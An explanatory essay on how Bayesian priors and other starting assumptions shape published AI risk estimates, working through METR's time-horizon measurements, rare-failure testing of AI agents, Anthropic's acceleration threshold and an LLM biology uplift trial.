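# Priors in published estimates of AI risk

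## What a prior is and when it decides the answer

Estimates of AI risk put a number on how well an AI system performs dangerous tasks, how much it helps people who want to do harm, or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Every such estimate combines data with assumptions made beforehand. The kind of assumption statisticians understand best is the prior, a probability distribution that the analyst assigns to an unknown quantity before using the data at hand. The prior usually makes little difference to the result when data are plentiful, but it can supply most of the result when they are scarce, as they often are for AI risk. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) count the lack of historical data among the main obstacles to quantifying AI risk. They describe a Bayesian approach to this problem that uses expert judgement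 as the prior and updates it with the results of model evaluations.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose an AI system attempts a task 20 times and succeeds twice. Nobody knows its true success rate p, the share of attempts that would succeed over a very long run.

The prior describes what an analyst believes about p before seeing the 20 attempts. It is a curve over all values from 0 to 100%, higher where the analyst thinks the truth more likely to lie. The likelihood measures how well each candidate value of p accounts for the results. If p were 10%, two successes in 20 would turn up about 28.5% of the time. If p were 30%, they would turn up only about 2.8% of the time, so the result favours 10% over 30% by a factor of about ten. The posterior is the updated curve, and Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives it by multiplication:

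posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The analyst multiplies the two curves at every value of p, then rescales the product so that the total probability is 1. Any value that has zero probability under the prior therefore keeps zero probability, whatever the data.

Analysts usually summarise the posterior with its mean and a credible interval (CrI), a range that contains the unknown quantity with a stated probability, often 95%. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines these terms the same way in its draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The interval's stated probability is conditional on the prior, the model and the data.

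### A worked example

For counts of successes and failures there is a convenient family of priors, the Beta distributions. The height of Beta(a, b) at p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a+b). The likelihood of s successes in n independent trials is proportional to p^s × (1−p)^(n−s). Multiplying the two simply adds the exponents, and the product is another Beta distribution, Beta(a+s, b+n−s). As the physicist G. D'Agostini (2004) explains in *Inferring the success parameter p of a binomial model from small samples*, the successes update one parameter and the failures update the other. The posterior mean is therefore

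(a + s) / (a + b + n)

Two analysts look at the same 2 successes in 20 attempts, a raw success rate of 10%. One uses Beta(1, 1), a flat prior that treats every success rate as equally likely. The other has watched similar systems fail at similar tasks and uses Beta(1, 19), which has a mean of 5% and puts most of its weight on low rates. The flat prior yields an estimate of 3/22, or 13.6%, which is nearly twice the 3/40, or 7.5%, that Beta(1, 19) yields. The 95% credible intervals are wide and overlap a good deal, running from about 3% to 30% under the flat prior and from about 1.6% to 17% under Beta(1, 19).

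If the system instead makes 2,000 attempts and succeeds 200 times, the raw rate is still 10%, but the two analysts' estimates are 10.04% and 9.95%. The difference between them no longer matters for most purposes.

The reason becomes clear if one rewrites the posterior mean as a weighted average:

posterior mean = [(a + b) × prior mean + n × raw rate] / (a + b + n)

A Beta(a, b) prior carries as much information as a+b observations, a number statisticians call its effective sample size. Beta(1, 1) counts for 2 observations and Beta(1, 19) for 20. With 20 real attempts, Beta(1, 19) makes up half of the total, so the estimate is midway between the prior's 5% and the observed 10%. With 2,000 attempts, it makes up about 1%.

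Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes*, discuss a trial of a drug for ankylosing spondylitis, a chronic inflammatory disease. The investigators gave the drug to 24 patients and a placebo to only 6, because eight earlier trials had recorded how 513 placebo patients fared. Response rates in those trials ranged from 12% to 37%, so each earlier patient had to count for less than a new one. Neuenschwander and colleagues estimate that the resulting prior carries as much information as 36 to 38 patients, about six times the number in the new placebo group.

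Outside simple cases, formulas for effective sample size disagree, and for this trial they gave values from about 26 to 91. Even for Beta priors, the formula that Neuenschwander and colleagues prefer, applied directly to the success rate, gives an effective sample size of 0 for Beta(1, 1) and only 1 for Beta(1, 19), which they find somewhat surprising. The plain a+b count has the advantage of being the prior's actual weight in the average above.

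### What counts as thin data

A prior matters most where data are thin, but the number of observations alone does not determine whether they are. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) revisited a published claim that attractive parents have more daughters in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*. The claim came from a survey of about 3,000 respondents. The proportion of girls was 8 percentage points higher among children of the most attractive parents, with a standard error (a measure of sampling noise) of 3.3 points.

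Under a flat prior, the estimate stays at 8 points, with a 99.2% probability that attractive parents are more likely to have girls. But the share of girls among births is very close to 48.5% across populations, and the known differences between groups are around half a point or less. Gelman and colleagues then tried a weakly informative prior, meant only to rule out implausible values, which allowed for a difference of up to half a point or a point. The estimate fell to 0.2 points. A sample of three thousand people is almost useless for detecting a difference this small, though it is easily large enough to detect one of 5 points.

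Extreme results need similar care, as in D'Agostini's example of 50 trials with no successes. A flat prior then leaves a 5% chance that the true rate is above 5.7%, which sounds reasonable, but also a 50% chance that it is above 1.3%. A physicist looking for a very rare process would be embarrassed to report the second figure, though both follow from the same posterior. An analyst who started from Beta(1, 999), which has a mean of 0.1%, would end with a mean of 0.095%, having learned almost nothing. Fifty failures in a row are good evidence against high rates, but they cannot distinguish a rate of one in a thousand from one in a million, because 50 straight failures are expected at either rate. Estimates of AI catastrophe usually face the same problem, because the record so far contains no catastrophes.

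*Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) gives a rule of thumb for such cases: the prior can strongly influence the result when the true probability of the event is around 1/n or smaller, where n is the number of observations. The paper also shows that a prior can give poor results even when its mean equals the true rate. A Beta prior with a mean of 0.001 and an effective sample size of 10 concentrates its weight near zero, well below its mean. When the true rate was exactly 0.001, the resulting intervals contained it only about 10% of the time.

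In some problems, the choice of prior doesn't change the result of interest. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), a paper on scoring language models, proves that ranking models by their Bayesian estimates under a uniform prior gives the same order as ranking them by plain averages, for any number of trials. If tasks are scored as success or failure and every model makes n attempts, a model with s successes gets an estimate of (1+s)/(2+n), so models with more successes still rank higher even though the prior changes their scores.

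### Why "uninformative" priors still carry assumptions

Choosing a prior with no information in it may not avoid the issue. Bayes argued that the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), was the right choice for someone completely ignorant, and the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used it in 1774. But Bayes seems to have had doubts, which were part of the reason his paper did not appear in his lifetime, according to the textbook section *Reference prior for the binomial likelihood*.

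Whether a prior is flat depends on the scale. A prior that is flat in p puts 99% of its weight on rates above 1%, which is a strong assumption when p is the chance of a catastrophe. When several orders of magnitude seem equally plausible, D'Agostini suggests a prior that is flat in the logarithm of p. Spread between one in a million and certainty, this prior puts half its weight below one in a thousand. Either prior could pass for ignorance, but they imply very different beliefs about rare events. The FDA warns drug companies that a prior that looks neutral on one scale can imply unintended beliefs on another.

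Gelman and colleagues go further and say nobody can rigorously define "noninformative". For a success rate, statisticians have at least three candidates: the uniform prior, the Jeffreys prior Beta(0.5, 0.5), and the Haldane prior Beta(0, 0), which is not a proper distribution until data arrive. Their posterior means compare as follows, with Beta(1, 19) added for contrast.

| Prior | Effective sample size (a+b) | 0 in 20 | 2 in 20 | 200 in 2,000 |
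|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane, Beta(0, 0) | 0 | no valid posterior | 10.0% | 10.00% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 2.4% | 11.9% | 10.02% |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 2 | 4.5% | 13.6% | 10.04% |
| Beta(1, 19) | 20 | 2.5% | 7.5% | 9.95% |

With no successes in 20, the uniform prior gives nearly twice the estimate of the Jeffreys prior. The gaps can be wider when the analyst compares two hypotheses. *A Review of Bayesian Hypothesis Testing and Its Practical Implementations* (2022) describes a case in which the Haldane, Jeffreys and uniform priors led to similar estimates but very different Bayes factors. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was 0.09 under the Haldane prior, 0.6 under the Jeffreys prior and 0.91 under the uniform prior.

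The uniform prior is still a reasonable default for ordinary test scores. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend it for small language-model benchmarks, so that the error bars reflect the benchmark results and not the analyst's opinion of the model. They also show that the usual textbook error bar shrinks to zero width when a model gets every question right, as if it could never get one wrong. With a uniform prior, the 95% credible interval for a perfect score on 20 questions runs from about 84% to nearly 100%. The Wilson interval, which doesn't use a prior, also performs well. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated models that were mostly strong or mostly weak, for which a uniform prior is a poor match, and its intervals were generally still at least as reliable as the textbook ones. These results are reasonable support for a uniform prior when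 a success rate of 30% or 70% would be unsurprising, but much weaker support for using one to estimate the probability of events that have never occurred.

### Checking how much the prior matters

A prior sensitivity analysis repeats an analysis under several reasonable priors and reports how the result changes. Depaoli, Winter and Visser (2020) describe the procedure in *The Importance of Prior Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Statistics*. The researcher chooses a prior in advance, fits the model, and then refits it under each of a set of competing priors. The researcher reports the original result as the main one and the others beside it. Replacing the original prior with one that gave a more appealing result would defeat the purpose. The competing priors should cover the range of real disagreement, and in medicine they may include a deliberately sceptical prior and a deliberately enthusiastic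 one.

In the worked example, the analysis would give a range of 7.5% to 13.6% for the 20 attempts and 9.95% to 10.04% for the 2,000. Whether the wider range matters depends on the decision. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any system with a success rate above 12%, the choice of prior would determine whether this system needed them after 20 attempts, but would make no difference after 2,000. Depaoli and colleagues stress that a result that depends on the prior is not a failed result, but readers need to know about that dependence.

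Guidance differs on how much checking is enough. *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines* (2021) allows a minimal check where the prior is broad compared with the posterior, but notes that results from small datasets tend to be more sensitive to the prior. Depaoli and colleagues want a full check even for vague priors, because such priors have distorted estimates in simulations with several kinds of complex model. In practice, a review that Depaoli and colleagues cite found a sensitivity analysis in only 16.2% of applied Bayesian studies in psychology over 25 years.

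### Where starting assumptions enter

So far, "prior" has meant a distribution that somebody wrote down. Many AI risk estimates contain no such distribution but still rest on choices that people made before looking at the data. We can call both "starting assumptions." They enter an estimate as a declared distribution, a model setting, or a person's starting view.

Only an explicitly stated distribution, such as Beta(1, 19), is always a prior in the strict sense. The analyst updates it using Bayes' rule, and a critic can replace it with another to see how the result changes.

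Model settings are choices inside the calculation. Some act as priors. A penalty that pulls estimates towards zero, for example, has much the same effect as a prior centred on zero. Others are assumptions that are not expressed as distributions, such as the shape of a curve. An analyst who fits an S-shaped curve to test results assumes how performance falls off on tasks harder than any in the test, and the test results cannot be used to check that assumption. Another setting is the baseline, the level of success or risk without AI. Suppose 10% of people complete a harmful task with AI's help. AI has doubled the success rate if 5% would have managed it anyway, but multiplied it by ten if only 1% would have. Data on the baseline are often lacking, a problem that Touzet and colleagues raise, and somebody then has to assume a figure.

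A setting of this kind can influence the result for longer than a declared prior. The influence of the Beta(1, 19) prior shrinks as attempts accumulate, but testing another thousand people with AI does not correct a wrong baseline. Some declared priors also keep their influence, because, as Gelman and colleagues describe, in some models the data determine only a combination of two quantities, and the prior on each continues to matter however much data come in.

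The remaining place is a person's starting view. A forecaster who answers "5%" has usually not stated a probability distribution or done any multiplication. The answer may start from a general attitude to technology, a remembered case, or the question's wording, if it mentions a figure or offers a particular range of options. Touzet and colleagues point out that an expert might give too much weight to a recent, widely reported failure because it comes easily to mind. A starting view resembles a prior in that weak evidence will not move the answer far from it, but nobody can calculate its effective sample size, and the forecaster may be unable to describe it.

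The following sections are ordered roughly from the most data to the least, so starting assumptions should matter little in the first estimates and make up most of the last. Capability evaluations come first because researchers can give a model many tasks and score each one. Uplift trials compare people working with and without AI, and sometimes very few participants succeed. Misuse risk models break an attack into steps and rely on experts for many of the probabilities. In expert surveys, researchers estimate the probability of an outcome directly, while in forecasting tournaments selected forecasters answer similar questions and their answers are combined. Reference classes and projections are the last of the estimates because an event like human extinction has no past cases to count. Clinical trials follow because that field has detailed guidance on how to choose, report and test a prior.

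## Capability evaluations: assumptions inside the statistical model

Capability evaluations have more data than any other kind of AI risk estimate, but starting assumptions still matter when analysts ask about tasks as long as the longest in the test or about failures too rare to have appeared in it.

### The time-horizon model and its penalty

The best-known example is *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running series of measurements by the research nonprofit METR. An AI model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

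The measurements from early 2026 rest on 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. METR paid professionals to do the tasks against the clock. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable human times and relied on expert estimates, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Each AI model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the passes and fails. In a research note on its modelling choices, METR gives the curve as

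p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where p is the probability of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. The same formula is easier to read as odds:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

When t equals h, the AI model has even odds of success. The slope β sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds. If β is 0, the model has a 50% chance of success on every task, whatever its length.

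METR meant to choose the h and β that make the observed results most probable. Until 3 March 2026, however, its code maximised a slightly different quantity:

C × log-likelihood − β², with C = 10

The subtracted term penalises steep slopes and is equivalent to a prior. In logarithms, Bayes' rule is log posterior = log-likelihood + log prior, plus a constant. A normal prior on β with mean zero and variance v contributes −β²/(2v). Dividing METR's expression by C gives log-likelihood − β²/C without moving its maximum, so the two agree when v = C/2. The code was therefore finding the peak of a posterior under a normal prior centred on a slope of zero, where task length has no effect. How strongly this prior constrains the slope in practice also depends on how the fit scales the weights it gives to tasks.

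METR calls the penalty a mistake and says that pulling slopes towards zero was not well motivated. It corrected this by raising C to 100,000, which makes the prior's standard deviation 100 times larger. The penalty is still in the code but no longer has any practical effect.

The pull towards zero made every fitted curve a little too shallow, which lengthened the horizons of strong AI models and shortened those of weak ones. Suppose the data show that a strong model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, which is odds of 4 to 1. The odds fall to even at four hours if the slope is 1, but at about 4 hours 40 minutes if it is 0.9, so a slope that is 10% too shallow lengthens the horizon by 17%. A weak model that succeeds on 20% of one-hour tasks has a horizon of 15 minutes with the steeper slope and about 13 minutes with the shallower one. Recent models resemble the strong model because they pass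 most of the suite, which has few tasks long enough to show where their success rate drops to half. Removing the penalty cut their 50% horizons by up to 20%, with smaller changes for earlier models.

METR computes the published error bars by resampling the tasks and attempts and refitting the curve each time. Every refit used the same penalty, so the error bars could not have revealed the problem.

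### How far other choices move the horizon

After finding one mistake, METR looked for other choices that might matter as much. Much of this work concerns Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest measured horizon in March 2026. Its corrected 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
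|---|---|
| Corrected logistic curve, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| One slope shared by all AI models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The shape of the curve matters because the logistic formula predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. A failure assigned a 0.1% chance reduces the log-likelihood three times as much as one assigned a 10% chance. A shallower slope reduces this penalty, so these failures flatten the fitted curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon. METR demonstrated this by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon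 nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

METR tried eleven alternatives. One capped the chance of success at 99.5%, others used curves with thicker tails, and some dropped the fixed formula and averaged results from tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, estimates from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Estimates for most other AI models varied less.

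To compare the alternatives, METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time, refitted each curve and checked how well it predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with a single slope for all AI models predicted best. METR had arrived at this version by testing a penalty that pulled each slope towards the average slope instead of towards zero. Predictions improved as the penalty got stronger, up to the limit at which all the slopes are equal. That limit is equivalent to an infinitely strong prior centred on a common value. Constraining the slope was evidently a good idea, but the old penalty pulled it towards the wrong value.

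Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that a shared slope improves predictions on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. They then questioned an assumption in both versions, that difficulty for an AI model rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. When they fitted a curve instead, it was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curves did better than the shared-slope model on all 12 measures. They also changed the horizons of several older AI models substantially, in some cases to values outside METR's 95% intervals. Those models had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, where the suite already has plenty of tasks, and more data of the same kind would narrow the intervals without correcting the shape of the curve.

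The choice of tasks can matter more than the curve. About 15% of METR's suite is public, so models might have seen those tasks in training. Dropping them usually changes a model's 50% horizon by 5 to 10%, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that drop comes from removing RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects how strongly a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

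Estimates of how long tasks take humans are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. To estimate the effect of noise, METR added more of it to the data, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced the Opus 4.6 horizon by 36%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. A cruder test, which capped every task's length at eight hours, reduced recent horizons by 10 to 15%.

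Some corrections raise the estimate. METR averages the times of successful human attempts and ignores failed ones, although a person who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the failures, which raised horizons by 28 to 47%. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) explains that people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's length, so either treatment is defensible.

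METR concludes that reasonable choices generally leave the results inside the existing intervals, and that task selection adds more uncertainty than the analysis does. That seems right for any one change, but the intervals are so wide that results can easily stay inside them. The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than twelve times the bottom. METR's own alternatives also mostly lower recent 50% horizons, and combining two of them, private tasks and the noise adjustment, brings the estimate down to the bottom of the interval. On METR's evidence, 12 hours was probably too high for the middle of the plausible range, though the treatment of failed human attempts could offset some of the reduction.

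The trend over time is much less sensitive. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, because an error that shifts all the horizons by a similar factor barely changes their growth rate. Extending that trend into the future requires further assumptions.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described this task suite as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next round of measurements in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), that round includes tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. Longer tasks should reduce reliance on the curve's far end,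 but Nguyen and Fithian point out that there is no reason to expect these tasks to follow the same straight line, so the shape will need checking again.

### Failures too rare to observe

Many safety questions concern failure rates well below 1%. Suppose a developer gives an AI agent 300 test jobs to see whether it ever takes a forbidden action, such as deleting a user's files, and it never does. The developer wants to know how many failures to expect in a million similar jobs.

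With a Beta(a, b) prior on the failure rate and no failures in 300 trials, the posterior mean is a/(a + b + 300), which depends almost entirely on a and b.

| Prior on the failure rate | Mean before testing | Mean after 300 clean trials | Expected failures per million jobs | Chance the prior gave to 300 clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 0.33% | about 3,300 | 0.3% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 0.17% | about 1,660 | 3.3% |
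| Beta(1, 9999) | 0.01% | 0.01% | about 97 | 97% |

The highest estimate is 34 times the lowest. Beta(1, 9999) carries as much information as 10,000 observations, so 300 trials without a failure only reduce its estimate from 100 failures per million to 97. An analyst who started from the uniform prior would need about 10,300 failure-free trials to reach the same estimate. The two priors would give estimates within 10% of each other after about 100,000 such trials.

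The last column shows that the clean record was likely under Beta(1, 9999) but had only a one-in-300 chance under the uniform prior. The uniform prior, with a mean failure rate of one half, poorly describes any agent that someone would consider releasing. Under Beta(1, 999), which has a mean of one failure in a thousand jobs, the clean record had a 77% chance. The test therefore gives little reason to prefer Beta(1, 9999) to Beta(1, 999), although after the test the first predicts 97 failures per million jobs and the second about 770. A developer who wants to use the lower number needs other evidence, such as the record of a very similar system.

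Running 300 trials may provide less evidence than the number suggests if many of them repeat the same tasks. METR estimates that measuring time horizons at 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. That number is reasonable because a system that fails 1% of the time would still complete 300 independent tasks without a failure about 5% of the time. But repeated attempts at the same task are often not independent. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an AI model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. In the extreme case where repeats always agree, ten attempts at each of 30 tasks are worth only 30 observations, not 300. If none of them fail, the uniform prior then gives a failure rate of 3.1%, or about 31,000 failures per million jobs.

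If 2% of the tasks in a benchmark are broken, a perfect system scores 98%, and METR notes that every AI model's 99% horizon would then be estimated as zero. No prior on the failure rate can correct this unless the analyst also models the broken tasks.

### How evaluators choose priors

Several groups have proposed Bayesian methods for scoring AI models that differ mainly in where the prior comes from. The simplest choice is to fix the prior in advance. *Don't Pass@k* proposes a Bayesian replacement for pass@k, a popular score that measures the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Its default prior is uniform. A fixed prior is easy to report, since every evaluator uses the same one.

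The paper also tests priors built from an older version of the same AI model. It simulates eight models answering 30 questions, changes each model slightly, and ranks the new versions by combining new trials with old ones. The old results improve the ranking when there are only a few new trials. But as new trials accumulate, using 16 old trials per question makes the ranking worse than it would have been under the uniform prior, because the old trials still count as evidence about a model that has changed. The paper gives no guidelines on how many old trials to include, leaving that to future work, so for now evaluators have to choose the number and should report it.

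Hierarchical models estimate part of the prior from the data. HiBayES, a framework that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, uses such models. A hierarchical model treats the success rates on related tasks as draws from a common distribution, and it estimates the centre and spread of that distribution along with the rates themselves. The estimate for a task with only a few attempts draws on results from the other tasks, while the estimate for a task with many attempts depends mostly on its own results. The same method could be applied to METR's slopes, as a compromise between giving every AI model its own slope and giving them all the same one. The analyst still has to choose priors for the common centre and spread. Those choices can matter when there are few groups, because four or five tasks, for example, provide little information about how much tasks vary.

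*Don't Pass@k* recommends adding trials until the credible interval reaches a width set in advance, and declaring one AI model better than another only when their intervals do not overlap. This reduces the testing needed for easy comparisons, but close ones still need many trials. In the paper's simulations, separating a model with a 60.8% success rate from one with 62.1% took about 200 trials per question.

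For rare failures, however, a stopping rule of this kind lets the prior also influence the result by affecting when testing stops. Suppose the rule is to stop once the 95% credible interval for the failure rate is narrower than a tenth of a percentage point. Under the uniform prior, this takes nearly 3,700 trials without a failure. Under Beta(1, 9999), the interval is narrow enough before the first trial, so the developer would never run the test. Anyone who uses such a rule should require a minimum number of trials that doesn't depend on the prior.

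The methods so far end with one posterior. Imprecise probability avoids choosing a single prior by carrying a whole set of them and reporting the range of answers. One convenient set contains every Beta prior with an effective sample size of 2, whatever its mean. After s failures in n trials, the posterior mean lies between

s / (n + 2) and (s + 2) / (n + 2)

After 300 trials without a failure, the estimated failure rate ranges from zero to 0.66% depending on the prior, or up to about 6,600 failures per million jobs. If the developer can tolerate 10,000, the agent passes under every prior in the set. If the limit is 1,000, it passes under some priors but not others, so the trials don't settle whether the agent meets the limit. Reporting a single posterior mean would have hidden this dependence on the prior.

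The approach has three weaknesses. With no failures, the lower end of the range stays at zero however many trials the developer runs, so the method can never rule out a perfect system. Someone also has to choose which priors to include in the set. An effective sample size of 2 excludes Beta(1, 9999), and a critic who thinks that prior is reasonable would want a larger set. Most importantly, when the two ends of the range point to different decisions, the developer needs a further rule, such as acting on the worst case, and that rule may affect the decision more than anything in the statistics.

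### Deciding whether a threshold has been met

In November 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether it had met a threshold in its safety policy for how much AI speeds up AI development. The threshold applies if the acceleration is observed or expected. Anthropic said it had met the threshold in an amended S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from its current models.

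A few days earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had examined much the same question. METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at the company reviewing internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main estimate is a speed-up by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. Under other analysis choices, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9.

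The analysis choices matter more for this acceleration estimate than they did for most time horizons. The lowest alternative estimate is well below the bottom of the interval and would mean that progress had barely sped up. The estimate is sensitive partly because acceleration is the current rate of progress divided by an earlier baseline rate. If the true earlier rate were 25% higher than estimated, the acceleration would fall from 1.9 to 1.5, even though Anthropic's current rate would be the same. METR lists an unusually slow historical period as one reason its estimate could be wrong. When it included models from all developers, the acceleration was 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

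Analysts also choose which models to count. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can still argue that there was a single jump and no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. Mowshowitz, who had already expected the result, changed little, but reports that many readers moved towards shorter timelines.

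The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its size. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of it, perhaps 80%, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR cited no decisive evidence for this. Anthropic had earlier tried to address the question by surveying how its staff used its models, as part of a February risk report. METR (2026) judged that the results provided little information about the overall level of risk, because of the small sample, the framing of the survey and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

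METR and Anthropic seem to disagree less about whether Anthropic has met the threshold than about when it did so and on what evidence. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was commenting on colleagues' work, said in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the line already.

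There is a good argument for letting expectations trigger a threshold. If the rule required observed acceleration, safeguards might come too late, because on these figures the measurement could be anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9, and the range would have to narrow first. Under Anthropic's policy, either observed or expected acceleration is enough, so an expectation can bring the decision forward but cannot delay it. However, outsiders find an expectation harder to check than a test score, because they would need to see the forecast, its range and the evidence behind it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

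## Uplift trials: how much rests on the prior when few participants succeed

Uplift trials compare people with and without AI, so they bear more directly on misuse than capability evaluations do, but they yield far less data. An AI model can attempt hundreds of tasks in a day, while a participant in a laboratory may need weeks to produce a single success or failure. If the work is hard, nearly all participants fail, and the comparison depends on the few who succeed.

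*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five biology tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use large language models (LLMs) and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The LLMs were leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers. The primary outcome was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

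### Nine successes

Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with LLM access cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If LLMs made no difference and the nine successes were split at random between the groups, four or more would be in the LLM group about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

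Two more successes in the LLM group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, also says in its public summary that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

The LLM group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture (69% against 55%) and virus production (18% against 12%), and slightly worse on molecular cloning (16% against 18%). None of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The difference in cell culture came closest (P = 0.059), and it was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the LLM group reached the step. Those 21 results are not independent, because they come from the same people, but they make it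 less likely that LLMs gave no help or made participants do worse.

### The effect assumed in advance

To decide how many people to recruit, a trial's designers have to assume how large the effect will be. Hong and colleagues used pilot simulations in which 53% of the internet group would succeed at cell culture, 58.5% at cloning and 42% at virus production. For the LLM group, the figures were 58%, 85.5% and 63%. If success on one task had no bearing on success on another, multiplying these would give completion rates of 13.0% for the internet group and 31.2% for the LLM group. Hong and colleagues assumed that people who did well at cell culture would also tend to do well at virus production, which raised the rates to 18.8% and 40.4%.

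A standard formula turns two such rates into a sample size. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with a 90% chance of detecting the effect, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two completion rates. With 18.8% and 40.4% this gives 72, close to the 75 that Hong and colleagues settled on. At those rates, a trial of this size would produce about 45 successes. It produced nine.

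The assumed success rates were further off than the assumed ratios between groups. For virus production, the pilot figures imply that LLMs would multiply the success rate by 1.5, and the observed ratio was 1.54, but the actual rates were less than a third of those assumed. For cloning, both the rates and the ratio were wrong. Because completing the sequence requires success at every task, these errors compounded. At the internet group's actual completion rate of 6.6%, the formula gives a required sample of nearly 350 people per group to detect a doubling, and about 2,500 to detect an increase of a third. Hong and colleagues estimate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which at this baseline is close to a doubling of the completion rate.

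The assumed effect determined how many people took part, and so how much any prior would count in the later analysis. A more optimistic assumption leads to a smaller trial, and the conclusion then depends more on what the reader already believed. The assumed effect is not strictly a prior, because nobody updated it with Bayes' rule and the test that produced P = 0.759 doesn't use it.

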